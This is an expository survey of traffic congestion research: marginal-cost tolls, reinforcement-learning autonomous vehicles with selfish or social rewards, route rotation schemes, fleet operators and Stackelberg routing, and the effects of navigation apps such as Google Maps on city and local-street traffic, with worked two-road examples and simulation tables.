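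The simulations are better evidence. They covered 15 networks, with 30 runs of 10,000 rounds for the chosen settings. On average, mean travel time ended 0.2 per cent above the optimum with tolls and 9.3 per cent above it with plain Q-learning. The abstract reports this difference as a 9.1 per cent reduction in congestion. That figure depends heavily on the choice of networks, because 11 of the 15 are variants of Braess's network.

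| Network | Above optimum, plain Q-learning | Above optimum, with tolls |
|---|---|---|
| Braess variant with two origin-destination pairs | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Anaheim | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Sioux Falls | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Tolls removed between half and two thirds of the excess travel time on the three city networks, but that excess was small. Ramos and colleagues expect larger benefits in practice because they put the difference between equilibrium and optimum in real cities at around 30 per cent. That figure comes from Youn and colleagues' peak values for single streams of traffic, so it is a poor guide to how much travel time a whole city could save.

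The toll in these simulations is only a number in the reward. If vehicles calculated it on real roads, their owners would have a reason to tamper with the device that reports it. If nobody collected the money, a vehicle trained with tolls would delay its owner to save other travelers time.

### Drivers who value time and money differently

A toll of a fixed amount has more effect on some people than on others. Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe a driver's cost as

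(1 − η) × travel time + η × toll,

where a higher η means that the driver cares more about money. If *f* is the travel time and *m* the marginal-cost toll, they charge each driver *m*/η + *f*. Substituting this toll into the cost gives *f* + *m* for every driver, so all of them compare routes as the optimum requires.

In the two-road example, a driver with η = 0.25 would pay 35 for the narrow road and 20 for the wide one, and a driver with η = 0.8 would pay 21.25 and 20. Even the wide road has a toll, although its drivers don't delay each other. To keep the total charge down, the scheme returns part of the revenue in equal shares to everyone with the same origin and destination, so their routes compare almost as before.

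In simulations on the same 15 networks, mean travel time ended 0.2 to 0.4 per cent above the optimum, whether or not half the toll revenue was refunded. The group's earlier toll method, which ignores differences in preferences, left mean travel time as much as 2 per cent above the optimum when preferences varied widely.

Drivers can lower their toll by claiming a higher η than they have. The system therefore checks every 100 rounds how often each driver avoided the route that would be cheapest given the reported η, and fines those who did so more often than exploration would explain. In the simulations, misreporting lengthened trips by less than 1 per cent, and the checks and fines removed this effect. But at the optimum, all used routes cost the same under any reported η, so a few drivers who overstated η and always took the narrow road would look like honest drivers. Other drivers would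 move off that road, so total travel time would not rise, but the drivers who overstated η would pay too little.

Tolls need not be personal in the static model. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work proving that link tolls charged equally to all drivers can always support the optimal flows, even if drivers value time differently. On the narrow road, the toll would be the price that exactly 250 drivers choose to pay. The authority would need to know how values of time vary across the population, but not each driver's value.

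### Charging a vehicle for the total time it adds

A designer who controls a vehicle's reward can include the delay to others directly. Let *T* be the total travel time of all drivers, and *T*₋ᵢ the total if driver *i* stayed at home and everyone else kept their routes. The difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced, is

−(*T* − *T*₋ᵢ) = −(*e*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the driver's own travel time and *m*ᵢ the delay it causes to all others. *T*₋ᵢ doesn't depend on which route driver *i* would have taken. If a change of route improves the driver's reward by one minute, it must therefore lower *T* by one minute.

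This gives *T* the role that Beckmann's *B* has for selfish drivers. Total travel time falls whenever a single driver switches to a better route. There are only finitely many combinations of routes, so drivers who switch one at a time must eventually stop. No switch can lower *T* at the optimum, so the optimum is an equilibrium.

The system optimum may not be the only equilibrium under difference rewards. Suppose two drivers choose between a main road and a shorter side road whose traffic must give way. If both take the side road, each trip takes 10 minutes, for a total of 20. If both take the main road, each takes 12, for a total of 24. If they split up, the driver on the side road takes 16 minutes and the other takes 11, for a total of 27. When both are on the main road, a driver who switches alone raises the total from 24 to 27, so neither will switch, even with difference rewards. They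 would have to switch together to reach the optimum. In Wardrop's continuous model this cannot happen if total travel time is a convex function of the flows, because the marginal-cost condition then holds only at an optimum.

Giving every driver the same reward, −*T*, would create the same equilibria but make learning harder. With 300 drivers on the narrow road, one driver who leaves lowers the total by two minutes. If 20 others leave on the same day, they lower it by about 32 minutes, and the learner can't tell how much of the drop it caused. Subtracting *T*₋ᵢ removes most of this noise.

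When travel time depends only on the number of vehicles on each link, *T*₋ᵢ is easy to calculate. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) explains that one can subtract one vehicle from the count and apply the cost function again. But a simulator that moves individual cars has to rerun the whole day without that vehicle.

### A network without a conflict

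*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* tested a related reward on the previous section's network, which has two routes and 22 drivers. Ten vehicles again learned while the 12 simulated people stayed on the short route. Everyone taking that route is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum.

The table gives average trip times in seconds after training, from simulations in which the same route choices always gave the same travel times. MAPPO and IDQN (another name for IQL) appeared in the previous section. UCB is a simple rule that favours routes that have done well or rarely been tried.

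| Algorithm | Selfish: vehicles | Selfish: people | Social: vehicles | Social: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

Some of the social vehicles were close to the optimum after only 100 days of training. Selfish vehicles would have reached the same state if they had learned successfully, so the experiment shows that information about delay to others can speed up learning, but not that the reward can overcome a conflict between a driver's interest and everyone's.

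The reward also differs from the difference reward because the delay a vehicle causes each other vehicle goes through a function that never exceeds 1. A delay of 21 seconds therefore counts hardly more than one of two seconds. The main experiments multiplied the sum of these values by 200. A vehicle was therefore rewarded mainly for delaying as few others as possible. That worked here, but on another network it could favour a route that delays one driver by ten minutes over one that delays two drivers by a few seconds.

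The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten vehicles' routes and found the same single equilibrium with and without the social term. They also gave a proof, which they expect to extend easily to larger networks, but it assumes that a vehicle's faster route also delays others less. The opposite is true at the optimum in this section's main two-road example, where the narrow road is faster for the driver but delays others more. If the assumption held everywhere, a social reward would be needed only to speed up learning.

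They ran another test in St. Arnoult, where the equilibrium and the system optimum differ. Ten of the 111 vehicles learned for 300 days. Total travel time was 27,489 seconds with the social reward and 27,494 with the selfish one. This 0.02 per cent difference is well within the variation between runs. The ten vehicles together saved about seven seconds, almost all of it on one vehicle's trip.

### Social vehicles in Ingolstadt

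The October 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues, whose selfish vehicles appeared in the previous section, is a stronger test. In Ingolstadt, the 414 autonomous vehicles received the reward

−*e*ᵢ − β*m*ᵢ,

with *m*ᵢ measured in full. At β = 0 a vehicle is selfish, and at β = 1 it receives the difference reward. The table gives changes in average travel time compared with the traffic before the autonomous vehicles arrived. The figures for β = 0.2 are approximate.

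| β | Human drivers | Autonomous vehicles | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| 0.1 | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |
| 0.2 | +1.0% | −2.5% | −0.4% |

With a weight of 0.1, human drivers lost less and the autonomous vehicles gained as much as before. The overall gain rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is about one standard deviation across the three runs, but Psarou and colleagues report that the effect was consistent across runs, cities and shares of autonomous vehicles. Nobody has calculated the optimum for this traffic, so we can't tell how much of the possible saving 0.88 per cent represents.

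At β = 0.2, the autonomous vehicles lost a third of their advantage, and traffic as a whole did slightly worse than with selfish vehicles. At β = 0.5, both did even worse. In Provins, traffic as a whole did worse at β = 1.

Theory predicts instead that if all drivers in the two-road example give the delay they cause others a weight of β, the narrow road has 500/(1 + β) drivers at equilibrium.

| β | Drivers on the narrow road | Mean minutes | Share of possible saving |
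|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 20.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 455 | 19.59 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 417 | 19.31 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 18.89 | 89% |
| 1 | 250 | 18.75 | 100% |
| 2 | 167 | 18.89 | 89% |

Travel time should keep falling until β reaches 1. Human drivers don't change this prediction for Ingolstadt, because their learning was switched off once the autonomous vehicles arrived. With human behaviour fixed, every route switch that improves a β = 1 vehicle's own objective still lowers expected total travel time.

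Noise is the most likely explanation. Removing one car from a detailed simulation slightly changes gaps and waiting times at many junctions, and *m*ᵢ adds up the effects on 1,034 other vehicles. If each of their trips changed at random by about one second, the sum would vary by about 32 seconds. A weight of 0.1 reduces this to three seconds, but at β = 1 the noise could easily hide the difference between two routes. The vehicles may therefore have failed to learn which routes were best under the larger weights. They may also have overreacted to each other, as drivers do with the daily toll, or settled at one of several equilibria.

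To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could move each of the 414 vehicles to each of its three other routes, one at a time, after training with β = 1, and check whether total travel time falls. If many of these 1,242 moves lowered it, the vehicles had not finished learning. If none did, the vehicles had reached an equilibrium, and any remaining loss would be due to that equilibrium.

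### Who bears the burden

Removing 414 vehicles one at a time on each of 10,000 days requires 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the social reward only to the vehicles whose route choices most affect total travel time. They ranked the vehicles using 800,000 simulated days with varied route choices. When only the top 40 per cent received the social reward, the number of extra simulations fell to about 2.5 million, including those needed for the ranking.

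The table again gives changes in average travel time, all with β = 0.1.

| Social vehicles | Human drivers | Social vehicles' trips | Selfish vehicles' trips | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.06% | −3.79% | – | −0.88% |
| Top 50% | +1.17% | −3.51% | −4.05% | −0.81% |
| Top 40% | +1.25% | −3.30% | −4.10% | −0.76% |
| Top 10% | +1.50% | +0.18% | −4.21% | −0.61% |
| Random 10% | +1.60% | −3.45% | −3.78% | −0.54% |

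When only the top 10 per cent were social, these roughly 40 vehicles had slightly longer trips than the people they replaced, while the selfish vehicles gained more than in any other test. Some of the difference may be due to the social vehicles' particular trips, since the table doesn't show how they would have done if selfish. Still, the social vehicles gained less than the selfish ones in every mixed group.

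Few buyers would choose a car that makes this sacrifice if their neighbours' cars did not. The reward works only if whoever trains the vehicles adopts it and passengers can't override the chosen route. A rule that applies to all vehicles would require more computation than one that singles out the most influential trips, but it would be easier to defend.

### Tolls that change through the day

A toll for the half-hour rush has to prevent the queue on route 1. A toll equivalent to five minutes of travel makes the 10-minute trip on route 1 without a queue as attractive as the 15-minute trip on route 2. The near-optimal split, with 20 drivers a minute on route 1 and 10 on route 2, is then an equilibrium. For the exact optimum, the toll should fall steadily from the equivalent of five minutes to zero over the last 3.33 minutes of departures, when a short queue does little harm.

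However, a toll worth exactly five minutes also makes many other splits equilibria. If everyone took route 2, each trip would take 15 minutes, and nobody would gain by paying the toll to save five minutes. With a toll worth 4.9 minutes, drivers prefer route 1 until the wait there reaches 0.1 minutes, which keeps a queue of two vehicles and holds the flow at 20 a minute. Learners are therefore more likely to reach the good state if the toll is slightly below five minutes.

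Tolls can also spread departures. In Vickrey's bottleneck with 900 commuters, the authority could charge the equivalent of 18 minutes for arriving at 9:00, with the toll falling to zero for arrivals at 8:24 and 9:09. The toll replaces the queue, and each commuter's toll and penalty for arriving early or late still add up to the equivalent of 18 minutes.

Whether tolls can always support the dynamic optimum depends on the number of destinations. In 2025 Graf and colleagues proved that time-varying tolls can turn any optimal flow into an equilibrium when there is one origin and one destination, links have Vickrey queues, and departure times are fixed. The tolls work even if drivers value time differently, and they are the same for everyone who enters a link at the same moment.

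With several destinations it can fail completely. Graf and colleagues construct a network with five groups of drivers in which no toll supports any optimal flow:

1. Two groups share a link on the way to their destinations. If the first gets there early, it forms a queue that delays the second.
2. The second group then reaches another link just as a long stream of traffic starts to use its full capacity. The resulting queue can't clear, so it delays everyone in that stream.
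3. A different group can prevent this by driving on past its own destination and around a loop. This holds up the first group just long enough for the second to get through.

The few drivers who go round the loop lose some time, but they save time for everyone in the long stream. No toll can make them go round it, because a driver who has arrived can stop. The longer the stream lasts, the more time is lost if nobody takes the loop, so the ratio between travel time at the best equilibrium with tolls and at the optimum has no upper limit. A traffic light that held back the first group might save the same time, which suggests that some networks need signals as well as tolls.

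In 2026 Graf and colleagues described more generally which flows tolls can support. If all drivers share a destination and minimise travel time plus tolls, the main requirement is that nobody drives on after reaching it. With several destinations, no toll can support a flow if, with travel times held fixed, drivers could lower their combined cost without putting more traffic on any link at any moment.

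These tolls may have to change from minute to minute. Constant tolls are simpler but can create several equilibria. Rosner and colleagues explain that this can happen because some drivers take a longer, cheaper route and then queue behind others who left after them, so later departures can affect earlier ones.

### Taking turns on the slow road

At the optimum of the two-road example, 250 drivers travel for 15 minutes on the narrow road and the other 750 travel for 20. If the same people always had the short trip, the others might object. But if each driver takes the narrow road one day in four, everyone averages 18.75 minutes, less than the 20 minutes at user equilibrium. Hoffmann and colleagues call such a rotation a Wardropian cycle. Traffic is at the optimum every day, and by the end of the cycle all drivers with the same origin and destination have the same average travel time.

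A cycle can always be built by arranging the *Q* drivers in a circle, giving each a place on one of the routes, and moving everyone along one place each day. After *Q* days, each driver has used every route as many times as that route has places. If a number *M* divides the flows on all the routes, drivers can move *M* places at a time and finish in *Q*/*M* days. Here *M* is 250, which gives four days. If the optimum had 251 drivers on the narrow road, no number above 1 would divide both flows, and an exact cycle of this kind would take 1,000 days.

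In the Barcelona model, half of the cycles last 11 days or less, but 5 per cent last more than 90 and the longest lasts 777. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule that gives the fastest routes each day to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. It doesn't always equalise travel times exactly, but after five days it had reduced their measure of inequality by 84 per cent. For 80 per cent of origin-destination pairs, the slowest route used at the optimum takes less than a minute longer than the fastest, so the sacrifices are also small.

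Hoffmann and colleagues put the total saving at 670 vehicle-hours a day, although the totals in their comparison of cities imply about 490. Rotation also can't help origin-destination pairs whose average trip is longer at the optimum than at equilibrium, because it only evens out travel times between drivers who make the same trip. They suggest limiting the optimum to flows that make no pair worse off, but leave the calculation to future work.

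People can sometimes work out a rotation by themselves. *How individuals learn to take turns* describes how alternating cooperation emerged in route-choice experiments with small groups. The Q-learners in the earlier sections could not do this deliberately because they have no record of whose turn it is. In a large city, a central service would have to assign the routes.

Drivers would then have to follow the assignment even when another route would be faster. On any day, each of the 750 drivers on the wide road could save almost five minutes by switching. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* cites a proof that, when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, recommendations that drivers have no reason to disregard can only lead to a Nash equilibrium. The service therefore has to rely on what drivers expect to gain or lose on later days.

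Hoffmann and colleagues argue that everyone might comply voluntarily, because members travel faster on average than at user equilibrium, and that the service could expel those who don't. But user equilibrium is the right comparison only if the scheme collapses when somebody leaves. If the others carry on, an expelled driver can take the narrow road every day and travel for about 15 minutes, while members average 18.75. Each driver who leaves also takes a place on the narrow road from the members. Once 100 drivers have left, members average 19.2 minutes, and once 250 have left, members are on the wide road every day and save no time by belonging. A lasting rotation would need a penalty on non-members, such as a toll for using the narrow road.

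## What happens to other drivers when a fleet chooses its own routes?

Members of a rotation scheme lose time when outsiders take the space they leave on the fast road. The operator of a taxi or delivery fleet faces the same problem if it keeps some vehicles off a road to reduce congestion there. Unlike Wardrop drivers, who each minimise their own travel time, the operator wants to minimise the total travel time of its vehicles. It therefore takes into account the delay they cause each other, but not the delay they cause other drivers.

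### A fleet on two roads

Suppose a link carries *x* vehicles, of which *y* belong to the fleet. An independent driver cares only about the travel time *t*(*x*). For the operator, sending one more vehicle along the link costs

*t*(*x*) + *y* *t*′(*x*),

which is that vehicle's own time plus the delay to the fleet's other vehicles on the link. The full marginal cost is *t*(*x*) + *x* *t*′(*x*), so the more of the traffic an operator controls, the closer its choices come to the system optimum.

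In a mixed equilibrium, no independent driver can save time by switching routes, and the operator can't reduce its fleet's total travel time by rerouting vehicles while everyone else's routes stay the same.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 drivers in the two-road example join a fleet. Traffic starts at user equilibrium, with 200 fleet vehicles and 300 independent drivers on the narrow road. Each fleet vehicle there adds 20 + 200/50 = 24 minutes to the fleet's total travel time, compared with 20 on the wide road. The operator therefore moves fleet vehicles to the wide road until 100 remain on the narrow one. The narrow road then takes 18 minutes, and the fleet's average falls to 19.5.

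But the 300 independent drivers on the wide road can now save two minutes by switching to the narrow one. As they switch, the operator gains by withdrawing more of its vehicles from the narrow road. The process ends when 500 independent drivers and no fleet vehicles use the narrow road, and every trip takes 20 minutes again.

The fleet makes a lasting difference only if there are fewer than 500 independent drivers, too few to fill the narrow road by themselves.

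| Fleet vehicles | Minutes on the narrow road | Mean, fleet | Mean, independent drivers | Mean, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 600 | 19 | 19.92 | 19 | 19.55 |
| 800 | 17 | 19.44 | 17 | 18.95 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 18.75 | – | 18.75 |

Independent drivers benefit more than the fleet because they all use the narrow road, while most fleet vehicles take the wide one.

Competition between fleets reduces the benefit. If two equal fleets control all 1,000 vehicles, they send a total of 333 onto the narrow road, and the mean trip takes 18.89 minutes. With four equal fleets, it takes 19.2 minutes. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a comparable pair of roads, where traffic reaches the optimum only if a single operator controls every vehicle.

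### Fleets run for the public good

A city could instead use a fleet to reduce drivers' average delay. In Stackelberg routing, as *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level* (2016) defines it, a leader routes a fraction of the traffic to minimise the average delay of all drivers, knowing that the rest will settle at an equilibrium.

In the two-road example, a leader with 400 vehicles can't lower the mean trip time, because independent drivers fill the narrow road whatever it does. If the leader has 600 vehicles and sends them all along the wide road, the 400 independent drivers have an 18-minute trip and the overall mean is 19.2 minutes, compared with 19.55 for a selfish fleet of the same size. The leader needs 750 vehicles to reach the optimum.

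A theorem in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) shows how to find the smallest amount of traffic a leader must control to produce a chosen traffic pattern. It covers trips between one origin and one destination on networks made by joining links end to end or side by side. On parallel roads, the leader must supply every vehicle that the pattern puts on a road slower than the fastest one, because no independent driver would go there. Controlling those vehicles is enough, since the pattern puts all the others on equally fast roads. The leader doesn't need to know the link cost functions. It can try a routing, observe the resulting equilibrium and adjust, using at most as many trials as there are links.

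On general networks, traffic can reach the optimum only if every route that independent drivers use is both the fastest available and one where an extra vehicle adds the least to total travel time. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) uses this condition to calculate how many independent drivers the optimum can accommodate. If the fleet is too small to reach the optimum, finding its best routes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks.

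The leader does not have to be a central operator. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) proves that altruistic vehicles that each choose their own route reach the same equilibrium as a centrally managed fleet if travel times are convex. It also gives conditions under which adding such vehicles lowers total cost, raises it or leaves it unchanged.

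### Selfish, social and malicious fleets

*Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman et al., 2025) simulates 1,000 people who choose daily between a short route, which takes 5 minutes when empty, and a long one, which takes 15. Each person has a fixed preference for one route, often equivalent to several minutes of travel time, and chooses at random a tenth of the time. After 200 days, a fleet replaces some of these drivers. Every morning, its operator correctly predicts how many people will take each route, then divides the fleet's vehicles between the two.

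A selfish operator minimises its fleet's total travel time, a social operator minimises everyone's, and an altruistic operator minimises only other drivers'. A malicious operator maximises other drivers' travel time, and a disruptive operator does the same while giving some weight to its own fleet's travel time.

Small selfish fleets shortened their own trips but lengthened other drivers' trips. Once the fleet made up more than about a quarter of traffic, other drivers' trips became shorter than before, and shorter than the fleet's. The table shows average travel times in minutes when the fleet is selfish. The calculation uses the formulas of Jamróz and colleagues and assumes that people's expected travel times settle at the actual ones.

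| Fleet share | Fleet | People | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 10% | 14.2 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| 40% | 15.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 70% | 15.1 | 14.4 | 14.9 |

A fleet never does harm in the two-road example, but the small fleet does here because this traffic doesn't start at user equilibrium. By the same calculation, about 660 people take the short route at first, and it is almost four minutes faster than the long one. At user equilibrium, about 755 would take the short route and the mean travel time would rise to 16.4 minutes, while at the optimum about 600 would take it and the mean would fall to 14.8. People's tastes happen to keep traffic close to the optimum, and a small selfish fleet pushes it towards user equilibrium by sending all its vehicles along the short route. When Jamróz and colleagues simulated people who cared almost only about travel time, a selfish fleet shortened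 trips for both groups.

Small social fleets took the long route, losing time to save other drivers time. A large enough social fleet brought traffic to the optimum. This should take about 220 vehicles, because some people prefer the long route anyway. If all other drivers took the faster route, the fleet would need about 400.

Large fleets with malicious or disruptive strategies made traffic swing from day to day and lengthened everyone's trips, including their own. Yet when people could choose each day whether to drive themselves or join the fleet, these two strategies ended with the largest market shares. Jamróz and colleagues warn that operators might therefore prefer these strategies. Their model simplifies how people switch and assumes that the operator has perfect forecasts, but it shows that competition for customers may not push operators towards shorter trips.

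### Vehicles that learn a shared aim

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, tested similar aims with vehicles that had to learn. In a simulation of the small Hungarian town of Csömör, 1,200 people chose among three routes for 1,000 days. Autonomous vehicles then replaced 377 of them and learned for 3,000 days while the other drivers did not learn. For the last 2,000 days, everyone learned. The table shows the change in average travel times by the end, averaged over three runs.

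| Aim of the vehicles | Autonomous vehicles | Human drivers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: own time | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Collaborative: own and group's time | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Competitive: own time, and delay to people | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Social: own and everyone's time | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Altruistic: everyone's time | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Malicious: delay to people | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

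These vehicles shared an aim, but each had its own neural network and they did not communicate, so they were not a fleet in the strict sense. The first four aims gave almost the same result, which suggests that the vehicles gained by picking fast routes more reliably than the simulated people did, rather than by coordinating.

The altruistic vehicles were meant to reduce total travel time, but it rose by 7 per cent. This is probably because each vehicle's reward was based on the average travel time of all vehicles that set off within five minutes of it, which is a much noisier signal than a difference reward.

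### Averages that hide a transfer

With selfish vehicles, average travel time in Csömör fell by almost 1 per cent because the vehicles saved more time than human drivers lost. The savings equalled about 1.4 per cent of all travel time, and the losses about 0.5 per cent. Psarou and colleagues found the same pattern with selfish vehicles in Ingolstadt.

An average across human drivers can hide differences among them. Akman and colleagues found that people travelling between some pairs of places lost time, while others were unaffected or even gained. To find out whose trips get longer when a fleet shortens its own, a city therefore needs travel times for each group and each origin-destination pair, both before and after the fleet arrives.

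Some drivers can also gain a lot of time at the expense of others without changing the average travel time. For example, 100 drivers could save three minutes each while 300 lose one minute each.

### Navigation apps and the average trip

Navigation apps already influence the routes of millions of drivers. An app that gives each user the fastest route makes more drivers behave as Wardrop's first principle assumes. It is not a fleet operator in the sense above, because it does not account for the delay its users cause each other.

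In the Berkeley dissertation *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) models drivers without an app as people who know only some of the routes, and proves that the average excess cost falls towards zero as the share of app users grows. On a test network with a highway and two smaller roads, it reached zero when 18 per cent of drivers used an app.

A routing app that leads drivers to equilibrium can shorten or lengthen trips, as Cabannes illustrates with a version of Braess's network. If drivers without the app know only the route through the shortcut, every trip takes 4.25 time units when nobody has the app and 3.75 once half of the drivers do. If they know only the two routes that avoid the shortcut, every trip takes 3.5 units at first and 3.75 once half have the app. The app leads to the same equilibrium in both cases.

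*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a Google study, estimated from simulations of Salt Lake City that the app's users save 6.5 per cent of their travel time on average. The estimate does not cover drivers without the app, who may gain or lose time when users change routes.

### Traffic on local streets

Even if apps shorten the average trip, they can send through traffic past homes and schools. Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, modelled Los Angeles traffic as a mix of app users, who take the fastest route, and other drivers, who prefer large roads. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes their related paper, in which the total distance driven falls as more people use apps, but traffic on small roads rises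 sharply in relative terms because so few cars used them before.

Field data from the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles fit this account. Cabannes reports that evening traffic leaving at one exit tripled between 2013 and 2017. Travel times on four parallel surface-street routes rose by about 20 per cent between 2014 and 2015, while the freeway stayed about as fast. In Leonia, New Jersey, the mayor said that traffic on one road grew from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day between 2014 and 2017.

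None of these figures shows how much of the increase apps caused. Road sensors count cars but don't record why drivers chose the road, and the number of trips may also have grown. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 news articles about such problems, including congestion, pollution and accidents, and about responses such as street closures and turn bans. News reports are good evidence of which problems can occur, but not of how common they are.

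In a newer simulation with contrasting results, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) used route recommendations from services including Google Maps and TomTom to simulate morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic moved onto highways and main roads. In Florence, these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18 per cent when nobody followed the recommendations to 36 per cent when everyone did. In heavy traffic, emissions per vehicle fell at first as adoption rose, but in Rome four services eventually raised them above the level without any app.

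The two models disagree largely because they assume different things about drivers without an app. Thai and colleagues assume that these drivers stay on large roads, so apps can only move traffic onto smaller ones. Cornacchia and colleagues assign these drivers slightly altered versions of the simulator's fastest routes, which use small streets more than the apps' recommendations do. To predict how apps affect a particular street, researchers therefore need to know how drivers would choose routes without them. Cornacchia and colleagues also used recommendations that were based on typical traffic and did not respond to jams in the simulation, so they may overstate how much traffic concentrates when everyone uses an app.

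### A trial in ten cities

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, July 2026) reports a Google trial in which Google Maps acted somewhat like a Stackelberg leader. The app steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each of ten US cities. It sent them along alternatives with similar travel times and road types, which should limit diversion onto local streets. The new routing alternated with the usual routing from day to day over six months and changed fewer than 2 per cent of observed trips.

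Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the targeted segments. On all affected segments, including those that received extra traffic, they rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent at peak times. Because whole cities switched between the two methods, these figures include the effect on drivers who don't use the app, unlike the Salt Lake City estimate. Arora and Kreidieh conclude that all road users benefit, but average speeds can't show this. They give no separate travel times for drivers sent to other routes or for those already using them.

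The daily alternation also gave other drivers little chance to adapt. In the two-road example, a fleet of 400 shortens trips at first, but the gain disappears once independent drivers notice that the narrow road has become faster. A trial that kept the new routing for several months could show whether drivers return to the less congested roads and how much of the speed gain remains.
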